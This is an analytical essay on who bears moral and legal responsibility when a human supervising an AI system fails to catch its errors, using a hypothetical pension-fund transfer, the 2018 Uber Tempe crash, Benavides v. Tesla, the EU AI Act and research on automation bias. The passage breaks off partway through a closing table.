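The legal scholar John Danaher thinks we should welcome some responsibility gaps. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) discusses choices between two moral claims when nobody can satisfy both and neither outweighs the other. A doctor may have time to save only one of two patients, one aged 50 and the other 80. Whichever patient she saves, she will have failed the other, and the decision may weigh on her for years.

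Danaher describes three ways to cope with such choices. People can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, hand the decision to somebody else, or make it themselves and live with the consequences. Each has a drawback. Handing the decision to another person, for example, just moves the burden to that person. Danaher argues that a machine could sometimes make the decision with less harm, because it has no conscience to trouble. Nobody would then be fully responsible for the choice, but he thinks this can be worth accepting. He does not claim that responsibility gaps are always good, and he acknowledges that some automated systems make tragic choices harder to bear.

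One difficulty is that someone has to decide to use the machine. Lang and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, who holds that whoever delegates a task is responsible for it. On his view, if a hospital lets a program run a weighted lottery for scarce treatment, the clinicians who use it are as responsible for the result as if they had thrown darts at a board divided in the same proportions. This seems right about the choice of a lottery and its weights, which the hospital has to be able to defend. But a lottery can still spare a doctor from picking the patient who will die, which may be enough for Danaher's argument.

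His argument hardly applies to the pension fund, because nobody there faced a tragic choice. The fund had enough money to pay every pensioner, so it did not have to decide which twelve would go without. A manager who welcomed a responsibility gap here would only be avoiding questions about her plan.

### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* traces much of the disagreement to an older dispute about what responsibility is. On one view, a person is responsible because of facts about her, such as what she knew and controlled, and these facts determine whether it is right to hold her responsible. Peter Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) suggested the reverse order, in which our practice of responding to one another with resentment, gratitude and similar attitudes makes people responsible.

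If we start with facts about the person, a responsibility gap can easily arise, because those facts may not make anyone responsible, however much the pensioners want someone to blame. It is harder to see how a gap could arise if we start with the practice of holding people responsible. Among writers who start with the facts, Oimann and Tollon found some who believe in gaps and others who deny them, but they found nobody who starts with the practice and believes in gaps.

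The view that starts with the practice of holding people responsible may seem to make responsibility depend on whom most people blame. But small children would not become responsible just because most people began to blame them as they blame adults. Defenders of the view usually answer that a response such as resentment also has to be fitting, and resentment of a small child is not fitting even if it is common.

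This requirement brings the two views closer together in Ruth's case. A pensioner may well resent her before he has spoken to her. If she then shows him that she took proper care and had no reason to suspect these records, his resentment probably no longer fits. A natural explanation would be what she knew and could control, which is where the other view begins. The dispute matters more for what counts as evidence. If our practices are basic, a survey of whom people blame might be some evidence of who is responsible, but on the other view it may only be evidence about the people who took it.

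### The moral crumple zone

When people do find someone to blame, it may be the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of a whole system. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator is the part that crumples, protecting the technology and its suppliers' reputation.

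Porter and colleagues offer some reasons why this happens. The operator's failure to step in is often the most visible part of what happened, and stepping in was her job. She may also be the easiest person to sue, which has led other researchers to call people in her position "liability sinks". Doctors who use AI to help decide on treatment are at particular risk, because a hospital may encourage them to defer to the system and then treat them as the last safeguard against its mistakes.

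In the best-known example, one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only party held criminally liable. Prosecutors did not charge the Uber division that ran the tests, although investigators found serious failings in its engineering and safety culture. But Porter and colleagues also say that the driver was certainly negligent. If there was an injustice, it was that she alone was punished for a failure to which others had contributed.

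Because of cases like this, some people want to move blame from supervisors to designers, deployers and managers. In *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025) see a liability gap both when the law holds nobody liable and when it holds the nearest operator liable merely for being nearest. They suggest that the law could presume that everyone involved in developing, deploying and using a system is liable unless they can prove that they had no duty of care, though they admit that this might discourage innovation. By 2023, Matthias himself thought that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple, as he said in an interview with The Irish Times.

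These arguments give us a reason to look beyond Ruth, but they do not show that we will find a culprit. Blaming the manager just for being in charge would be as unfair as blaming Ruth for being nearby. It is also a mistake to conclude that there is a responsibility gap whenever the culprit is hard to identify. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) gives the example of stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it is to blame, even though he is long gone. The chapter also discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had not fitted warning lights for the captain. Several people were to blame, although it is difficult to say how much blame each of them deserves.

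### Who was responsible for what at the pension fund

For cases with many participants, Porter and colleagues propose asking which actor was responsible for which occurrence, and in which sense. Their main example is a crewless cargo ship. Its remote operator sees that it is about to hit another vessel but loses the connection before he can steer it away. The ship's collision-avoidance system takes over. Rain and salt have obscured the view from its cameras, so it fails to identify the other vessel in time, and several of that vessel's crew die.

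The operator failed to send a signal, but without a connection he had no control over that. He might still have been able to radio a warning to the other crew, and if so, they can blame him for staying silent. The owner may have neglected the cameras. The manufacturer decided that the collision-avoidance system was safe enough to install, but perhaps it should have foreseen that the system would fail in such weather. If we consider each event separately, we are less likely to overlook what other people did earlier just because the operator was helpless at the end.

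Porter and colleagues also divide moral responsibility in two. If a person helped cause an occurrence and meets the control and knowledge conditions, she is its author, and others may ask for her reasons. She is open to blame only if she also fell short of a moral duty or standard. Kiener's conditions for answerability are easier to meet, since they do not require that the person could have foreseen the harm.

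Applied to variant A, the method gives roughly the following picture.

| Actor | Part in the harm | Duty beforehand | Responsibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | It corrupted twelve records and sent no alert | None, only a task | Causal only |
| The agent's maker | It built an agent that asks for help only when entries conflict | To test the agent and tell buyers about its limits | To blame, and perhaps liable, if it neglected or hid this weakness |
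| The manager | She chose the agent, the ten minutes and the 5% | To weigh the risk and arrange adequate checks | Must answer for the plan, and is to blame if it was careless |
| The pension fund | It paid pensions from the new records | To pay the right people and give its staff what they need | Must pay what it owes, and is to blame if it made good oversight impossible |
| Ruth | She let the agent continue | To watch, respond, check and report | Must answer for her own part, but is to blame only if she should have done more |

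The table treats the fund as an actor in its own right. Porter and colleagues allow this because the law treats institutions as persons and most philosophers think that institutions can have moral duties. They do not extend this treatment to AI systems. They mark a machine's "decisions", "actions" and "omissions" with an asterisk to distinguish them from the kind a person can be blamed for.

They also say that people and institutions must bear moral responsibility and liability for what an AI system does, unless responsibility can disappear. Their own conditions do not guarantee this. If every row of the table turns out well, the method will identify several causes and several people who can explain what they did, but nobody to blame.

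### When everyone did their part

Suppose that the maker tested the agent thoroughly and told the fund that the agent corrupts about one record in 7,500. The manager found that her clerks would have made more mistakes. She expected about twelve errors and knew that a 5% sample would catch fewer than one of them on average. So she kept the old database, told pensioners whom to call, and arranged for staff to replace any missing payment the same day. Ruth did everything she does in variant A, and twelve pensions still went missing.

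People in other fields accept that some harm will occur even if everyone meets the standard. Lang and colleagues mention factories whose buyers allow up to 2.5% of a batch to be defective. The agent's error rate of about 0.013% is far lower, but the comparison is limited because a pensioner with rent to pay may not be able to wait for a missing payment, whereas a buyer can return a faulty item. The manager's arrangements for replacing payments are therefore very important, because without them her plan would have relied on about eleven people noticing that they hadn't been paid.

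Danaher reports that a European Commission study of automated vehicles distinguishes five possible responsibility gaps. There may be nobody to explain the harm, nobody to blame, nobody to pay for it, nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody who tries to be the sort of person who takes responsibility. At the pension fund, Ruth and the manager can explain what happened, the fund will pay, and several people had a duty to prevent such losses and took it seriously. Only someone to blame is missing, but nobody did anything wrong, so nobody ought to be blamed and Ruth's innocence does not create a responsibility gap here.

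In a less comfortable but probably more common version of the case, the maker did only the tests in its contract because it assumed that buyers would check the results. The manager chose a small sample because she assumed that the maker had tested everything. Ruth followed the manual because she assumed that the maker and the manager had worked out the risk. All three met the expectations set for them, but nobody asked whether the testing and the checks together were enough.

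Blame is much more plausible here. Custers and colleagues suggest that someone can be responsible for pointing out a problem without being responsible for solving it. The maker could not set the fund's checks, but it could have warned the fund that the agent does not report errors it fails to recognise. The manager had the best opportunity to connect the separate pieces of information, which was arguably the main part of her job. If the fund had divided the work so that this was nobody's job, the fund was at fault for that. The pensioners would be wrong to conclude that because each person had followed instructions, no one could be to blame.

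### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides the work of oversight in a similar way. Its strictest rules are for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. An agent that only copies pension records probably falls outside this class. But suppose a public benefits office used a similar system to decide who receives support, and employed Ruth to oversee it.

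The company that develops the system and puts it on the market is the *provider*. Under Article 14, it must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the user to put in place. As far as is appropriate, the overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when something is wrong, guard against trusting the system too much, override its output and stop it. Porter and colleagues mention that the provider must also assess whether the system conforms to the rules before anyone uses it.

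The benefits office is the *deployer*, because it uses the system under its own authority. Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

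The deployer assigns oversight to Ruth. Articles 14 and 26 require others to make her work possible, but give her no separate duties. A provider or deployer that breaches these obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for small and medium-sized companies). The Act sets no such fine for an employee merely for being the assigned overseer. A self-employed person who used the system in her own business would be a deployer and could be fined.

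This arrangement makes it harder, but not impossible, for an employer to use a supervisor as a crumple zone. The office could still discipline Ruth under her contract, and a national court could still find her negligent. The fines do not compensate anyone, so a person who lost benefits would need to rely on other laws.

The duties also do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before that date. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July 2026) gives the new dates. The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as deciding on benefits, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

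## When doing what was expected is not enough

The argument from breach clears Ruth in variant A only if the checks were adequate or she had no reason to see that they weren't. Her employer told her to check 5% of the records, and she did. But an employer can expect less than is reasonable, or more. If the manual had told her to compare all 90,000 records by eye before payment day, it would be unfair to blame her for failing, because nobody could have done it. If it had told her to look at ten records, she could have followed it exactly, and the pensioners could still ask why she thought ten were enough.

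### What a 5% sample can find

Ruth only has to see one corrupted record, because she would then stop the payment run and look for others. A larger sample than hers is more likely to include one, but it takes longer. If each record takes two minutes to check, the figures are roughly these:

| Share checked | Records | Chance of seeing none of the twelve | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 54% | 150 hours |
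| 10% | 9,000 | 28% | 300 hours |
| 20% | 18,000 | 7% | 600 hours |
| 50% | 45,000 | 0.02% | 1,500 hours |

Checking 20% of the records would have taken four people about a month of full-time work, and we are choosing that figure because we now know there were twelve errors. Ruth's 5% sample was a reasonable way to find out whether the agent was broadly working. If the agent had corrupted one record in every thousand, there would have been 90 bad records, and a 5% sample would have missed them all only about once in a hundred times. But the sample was a poor way to check that every pensioner would get paid.

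The manager who set the 5% could have known this without knowing how many errors there would be. She only had to ask how many it would take for the sample to probably reveal at least one, which is 14 for a better than even chance and 59 for a 95% chance. Choosing a sample size means accepting that some errors will probably be missed, so whoever chooses it ought to find out roughly which ones, or ask somebody who can work it out.

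It would be harsher to expect the same of Ruth. A clerk whose manager gives her a figure can normally assume the manager had a reason for it. That assumption becomes less reasonable if she has training in statistics, if the fund hired her for her judgment about such checks, or if something happens during the transfer that should make her wonder.

A simple program might have been a better remedy than a larger sample. It could have compared each new pension with the previous month's and listed every one that had changed. If such a program was cheap and easy to get, the pensioners have a much stronger complaint about its absence than about the sample size.

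### The tugs without radios

An American court dealt with a complaint of this kind in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing barges of coal up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Their owner had not supplied any, and neither had most other tug owners.

The owner could therefore say that it had followed its trade's usual practice. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but not always. A whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device, so a court has to decide for itself what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and with one the tugs' crews would have known to take shelter. The court found the tugs unseaworthy and their owner liable.

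So if every other pension fund also checked 5%, that would be evidence that 5% was reasonable, but not conclusive evidence. Common practice is even weaker evidence when the technology is new. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023) say in *What's my role?* that it can be unreasonable to hold someone liable who diligently followed good safety practice. They also point out that there is little agreement on what good practice is when a system relies on machine learning. A supervisor of such a system may therefore have no established practice to rely on.

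The court ruled against the company, which was responsible for equipping the boats with radios, and not against a deckhand. Similarly, it was the pension fund's job to provide the comparison program.

### Variant C: noticing and saying nothing

In variant C, Ruth does all her checks, but she has noticed that they are inadequate and tells nobody. She can't say that she trusted the manager's figure, because she didn't. She may have had no power to change the sample, but she could have reported the problem by email. She is to blame for keeping silent, because the fund put her there to protect the pensioners' money.

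It is harder to say whether Ruth is also to blame for the missing pensions. If the manager would have read the email and ordered a better check, her silence is part of the reason twelve people went unpaid, but if the manager would have ignored it, sending it would have made no difference. Often there is no way to find out afterwards which would have happened. It would be odd for Ruth to benefit much from this doubt, since it exists only because she never sent the email.

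How much she is to blame also depends heavily on what she had noticed. She would be more to blame if she had done the arithmetic than if she had only had a passing thought that 5% seemed low. She might have kept quiet because she believed the manager already knew, or because the fund had punished the last person who raised a problem. If she had given a clear warning and the manager had overruled her, most of the blame would move to the manager. One warning is probably enough when the risk is a few late pensions, but it might not be if the agent were setting doses in a hospital.

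International criminal law has a rule for superiors who fail to act on what they know. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under her effective control if three further things are true:

- The crimes resulted from her failure to exercise proper control over those forces.
- She knew that they were committing or about to commit such crimes, or should have known in the circumstances.
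- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them to the authorities.

The standard of knowledge is more lenient for civilian superiors, who must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them. Article 28 could not apply to Ruth, because corrupting a record is not a war crime and a machine can't commit one. But its two standards help distinguish her cases. In variant C, she saw the weakness in the checks and disregarded it. In variant A, she could be held responsible only under the stricter "should have known" standard, and only if a careful person in her position would have seen the weakness.

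The court's best-known decision on Article 28 concerns the words "necessary and reasonable". Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, sent his militia into the Central African Republic in 2002, where his soldiers murdered, raped and looted. The trial judges convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two. It held, among other things, that many of the criminal acts in the conviction fell outside the charges, and it criticised how the trial judges had assessed his efforts to control his troops. Bemba had ordered some inquiries, which the trial judges thought inadequate. The majority held that the trial judges had given too little weight to how hard it was for him to investigate in another country, and had been wrong to hold it against him that he also wanted to protect his militia's reputation. It said that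 a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and that judges should not simply list what he might have done in hindsight.

The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction, but the majority's warning about hindsight is still useful for judging Ruth. After the twelve pensions go missing, anybody can list ten things she might have done. She is to blame only if she failed to do something that she had reason to do at the time and was able to do, which in variant C was to speak up.

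### Variant D: taking a job she could not do

In variant D, the questionable choice comes before the transfer starts. Suppose Ruth never learned the codes in the old database, so she can mistake a corrupted record for a good one. One of the twelve turns up in her sample, and she passes it. At that moment she has no way of telling that anything is wrong. If we considered only that moment, we would have to excuse her.

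Holly Smith discussed such cases in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). One of her examples is a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. He does not know about the danger because he has not read his medical journal, which had just described it. Smith calls his failure to read the journal a "benighting act", because it leaves him ignorant, and the treatment an "unwitting" act. To blame the doctor for the baby's injury, we have to go back to his failure to read the journal. Philosophers call this tracing. We do the same with a drunk driver, who may be unable to steer by the time he reaches the bend but could have refused the drinks.

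In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas doubts that tracing works as often as people assume. He describes Jeff, a manager who lays off his employees rudely and sees nothing wrong with it. Jeff deliberately became rude as a teenager, after noticing that rude boys were popular. Most of us would blame Jeff for how he handles the layoffs. But as a teenager he could not have foreseen that he would one day lay people off, so it is hard to see how the blame could come from the choice he made then. Either we are wrong to blame him, or something other than tracing makes him blameworthy.

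John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that this requires the boy to foresee too much. It is enough that he could foresee treating people badly if he became a jerk, even if he did not picture the employees. Negligence requires no more detail either. But the reply helps less when the earlier choice was more innocent. Suppose Ruth had skipped an optional course on the old database years before, when she worked in another department and had no reason to think she would ever need it. It would be absurd to trace the missing pensions back to that choice.

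Variant D avoids Vargas's difficulty because Ruth knew when she took the job that she couldn't do it properly. She could foresee that she would miss errors, and she did miss one. Unless she had a good excuse, we can blame her for accepting the job and for the consequences.

She might have such an excuse. If she told the fund she didn't know the codes and it appointed her anyway, the fund knowingly took the risk. If she would have lost her livelihood by refusing, we might still think she should have told someone, but we would blame her less.

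Ruth's decision to take the job also may not explain why twelve people lost their pensions. If none of their records was in her sample, a supervisor who knew every code would have missed them too. Ruth would still be to blame for taking on work she couldn't do, but no more than if every pensioner had received the right amount.

### Variant E: setting the standard herself

In variant E, Ruth chose the ten minutes and the 5% herself, so she can't defend herself by saying that she kept to them, just as a driver can't excuse his speed by saying he picked it in advance. We have to judge her figures by what was reasonable for someone in a position to set them, the same standard that applies to the manager in the other variants.

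Whether she is also to blame depends on how she chose 5%. It might have been a sensible choice that turned out badly if she worked out what the sample could find, weighed this against the hours it would take, and arranged a quick way to replace missing payments. But if she picked it because it was a round number, she was careless with other people's money.

Suppose it was the round number, and she never thought to work out what the sample would miss. Gideon Rosen's argument in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) suggests that we should hesitate to blame her even then.

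1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it came from an earlier failure to inform herself, and she is to blame for that failure.
3. Either she did not know at the time that she was failing in this way, in which case the first two steps apply again, or she knew that she ought to do better and didn't.
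4. So if she is to blame at all, there was a moment when she knowingly acted against her own judgment of what she ought to do.
5. We can hardly ever be sure that there was such a moment.
6. So we can hardly ever be sure that she is to blame.

Rosen means this to apply very widely, because he thinks ignorance of what is right can excuse people, just as ignorance of facts can. The argument has some appeal in Ruth's case. We could search her whole career and never find a moment when she thought she ought to learn about sampling and then didn't bother.

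The second step is the most doubtful. In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher describes a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a dispute there and forgets about the dog. She never decided to neglect it, but most people would blame her, because she was quite capable of remembering and the dog depended on her. Ruth likewise had the time and ability to ask what her sample would miss, and in variant E nobody else was going to ask. That seems enough to blame her, even if she never knowingly did wrong. Rosen could reply that we are too quick to blame the mother as well. But his conclusion would also clear nearly every careless driver of blame, and many people will reject the argument for that reason.

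Even so, Rosen is right that people are more to blame for a fault when they know about it. Ruth had much more power over the checks in variant E than in variant C, but in C she saw the problem and kept quiet. If she merely failed to think in E, she may be more clearly to blame in C.

### Two careful supervisors

Suppose Dana supervises the same kind of transfer at another pension fund. She uses the same agent and follows the same instructions as carefully as Ruth does in variant A. Her agent also corrupts twelve records, but they happen to belong to former members who no longer receive a pension, so nobody loses money and nobody hears of Dana.

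Philosophers discuss such pairs as cases of moral luck, a term from two 1976 papers by Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. We constantly judge people by things they don't control, though this seems unfair. If two drivers run the same red light and one hits a child, we treat him very differently from the other, who did the same thing on an empty road. Nagel called this luck in how things turn out. He also described luck in a person's circumstances, in their character, and in the causes of their actions.

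Nagel would probably have denied that Ruth has bad moral luck compared with Dana. He too discussed a lorry driver who runs over a child, and he held that an entirely faultless driver will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. Moral luck comes in only if the driver was at least slightly negligent, for example because he had not had his brakes checked. Then he will blame himself for a death, whereas he would hardly have thought about the brakes if no child had run out. If Ruth and Dana were both careful, there is no fault for the outcome to make worse, so neither is to blame, even though Ruth has twelve people to answer to and Dana has none.

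The problem is real if both women behave as Ruth does in variant C. Both see that the checks are too thin and say nothing, but only Ruth's silence leads to people being harmed. On one view, they are equally to blame because they did the same thing for the same reasons. On another, Ruth is to blame for the resulting harm as well as her silence. Susan Wolf's *The Moral of Moral Luck* (2001) suggests a compromise. Other people should blame the two equally, but Ruth should take the harm more to heart, and we would think badly of her if she insisted that she was no worse than Dana. This allows for the difference people feel between the two cases without making Ruth a worse supervisor than Dana.

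The practical lesson is probably for Dana's employer. One of its supervisors keeps quiet about weak checks, and the employer will not find this out by waiting for complaints.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. She was on the loop, since her job was to watch the car drive itself and take over if necessary.

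The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), details what Uber expected of Vasquez. She had to monitor the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take control in an emergency. Uber prohibited phone use, and an operator could lose her job for using a phone while driving. Vasquez had completed the three-week training programme, which covered jaywalking pedestrians, and had driven the route 73 times with the system on.

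The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and something else, and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it couldn't predict where she was going. It registered an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. But Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking very hard, in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over. After that second, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down gently.

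Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. Her last look began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. She started to steer away 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB concluded that she had been watching a television show on her own phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read work messages on another. If so, we might judge her less harshly, but she still wasn't watching the road.

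*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. The NTSB's figures suggest that she did not have to. An attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and react, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. (Whether people can stay attentive for hours while a machine drives is a different matter.)

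Uber had meanwhile removed most of the other protections. Five months before the collision, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, because the two systems interfered with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the event. A camera faced the driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. So Uber had good evidence that some operators were not doing what it expected, and it still relied on one operator per car to prevent a death.

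The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It found that Uber contributed through its poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, and its lack of measures to keep them from trusting the system too much. Herzberg's crossing where she did and the state's insufficient oversight of such tests were also contributing causes. The agency does not assign blame, so "probable cause" does not mean it found Vasquez to blame. Its chairman called the crash the last link in a long chain of decisions by a company that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car Crash Death* (2019).

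Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that the prosecutor told the court her only job was to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that Uber should share the blame because such a crash was bound to happen eventually once the company left operators alone in the cars.

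Both of them could be right. Vasquez did not do what was expected of her, in any sense of "expected", so she is much closer to Ruth in variant B than in variant A. But a company that relies on a rule to keep people alive has to check whether its staff follow it, and Uber hardly tried, although this does not reduce Vasquez's own failure.

Luck also affected what happened to Vasquez. Of the 18 operators whom Uber caught using their phones, nine were retrained and nine were fired. We don't know how long each had looked away from the road, and some may have been less careless than she was. But if any of them did the same thing she did, the main difference is that nobody was crossing the road at the time.

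### Benavides v. Tesla

The Tempe prosecution could establish only whether Vasquez had committed a crime. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a civil jury had to divide responsibility between a driver and the company that made his car. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked car, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly injured.

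The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records McGee's testimony that it was his job, not the car's, to notice a stop sign. But he also said he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. In the three months he owned it, he received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and resume using Autopilot. Tesla recorded all this without significantly restricting his use of Autopilot. The owner's manual warned that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let drivers use it on roads like this one.

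In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the main theories of how Autopilot's design was defective were that Tesla had not confined the system to the roads it was made for and had not done enough to make sure drivers paid attention. The verdict suggests the jury agreed. Tesla owes about $243 million, of which $200 million is punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant.

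It was reasonable to expect a driver to follow the manual's warning. But people can expect the company to do more than write a reasonable warning, especially if it can see that a driver keeps ignoring the warning and could easily make the car enforce it. The pension fund would be in a similar position if Ruth had reported every week that the checks were too thin and the manager had filed her reports without reading them.

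Tesla disagrees and has argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Insurance Journal, 2026). In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. It argues there that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side answers that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in autumn 2026.

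## What a supervisor on the loop can see and stop

Whether Ruth is to blame in variant A also depends on how much control she had. She could have stopped the agent at any time, but nothing she saw gave her a reason to.

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites a list of four things an overseer needs: an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on her own judgment, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. How far Ruth's ignorance of the twelve records excuses her depends on whether a careful person watching the same agent would have found out about them.

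### Why reliable systems are hard to watch

In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues use "the control problem" to mean that people who supervise a reliable system tend to become complacent or defer to it too much. They give four causes. The system may work too fast, or in too complicated a way, for a person to follow. People struggle to keep watching a display where almost nothing happens. They come to trust a system that has been right for a long time. Their own skill at the task also fades without practice.

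Supervision gets harder as a system improves, and is hardest when the system is very good but still needs somebody to catch its mistakes. A clerk who finds an error every few minutes has a reason to stay alert, but Ruth's agent corrupts only one record in 7,500. At two minutes a record, she would have to check for about 250 hours, on average, to find one error. Zerilli and colleagues accept that some systems may become so dependable that it is safer to leave them alone.

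Rare errors are also easier to overlook. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. Comparing two pension figures is a different task, so the numbers may not carry over. But if Ruth overlooked 30% of the corrupted records she checked, her chance of finding none of the twelve would rise from 54% to about 65%.

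Training does not remove the problem. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model. Half received sound advice throughout, and they averaged about 85% for diagnostic reasoning. The others received deliberately wrong advice in three of the cases and averaged about 73%. This was a small study of people in the loop, who made every diagnosis themselves. People who only watched would probably not do much better.

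Evidence from everyday use is more mixed. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic studied people using its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on it, rather than simply losing interest. However, interruptions show only the problems that users noticed, and Anthropic was studying its own product.

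An employer can address these problems by planting errors for reviewers to find. Airports insert false images of weapons into luggage scans to keep screeners alert and to measure how many they miss. The pension fund could have put a few errors into Ruth's sample for the same reasons. Ruth could hardly have done this herself, because she would have known where the errors were.

### What even a tireless supervisor could not change

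Chiodo and colleagues ask how much a supervisor could change even if she never got tired. They model the AI system as an oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, send a question to something outside itself and continue with the answer. In their model, a person supplies the answers. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers could lead to different results. Being able to stop the program does not make a query real, because stopping it produces no result.

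They distinguish three arrangements by the number of real queries:

- **Trivial monitoring:** There are none, so the person can only let the program finish or stop it.
- **Endpoint action:** There is one, at the end, and the person's answer is the result.
- **Involved interaction:** There are several, and the program continues its work with the person's answers.

A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject allows her only trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes to choose from, she has endpoint action. If it plans the trip with her, asking about stops and types of road along the way, she has involved interaction.

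The pension transfer combines these arrangements. When the agent alerts Ruth to two conflicting entries, her answer can change what it writes, so the alert is a real query. She can also correct any faulty record she finds in her sample. But if a record raises no alert and falls outside the sample, her only option is to stop the whole transfer. This was the case for all twelve corrupted records in variant A. It would be misleading to cite her answers to other alerts as proof that she had control over those twelve.

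Chiodo and colleagues recognise that the model leaves out human limits. In theory, a designer could replace twenty yes-or-no questions with a single choice from a list of every combination of answers, but the list would have more than a million entries. To account for these limits, they also classify what can go wrong in practice. The pension fund examples below are this report's own.

| Where the failure begins | Examples from Chiodo and colleagues | What might happen at the pension fund | Who could prevent it |
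|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | Wrong outputs, unexpected inputs | The agent copies a wrong figure and sends no alert | The maker |
| The process | Too little power or time, late warnings | Several alerts arrive in the same ten minutes | The manager |
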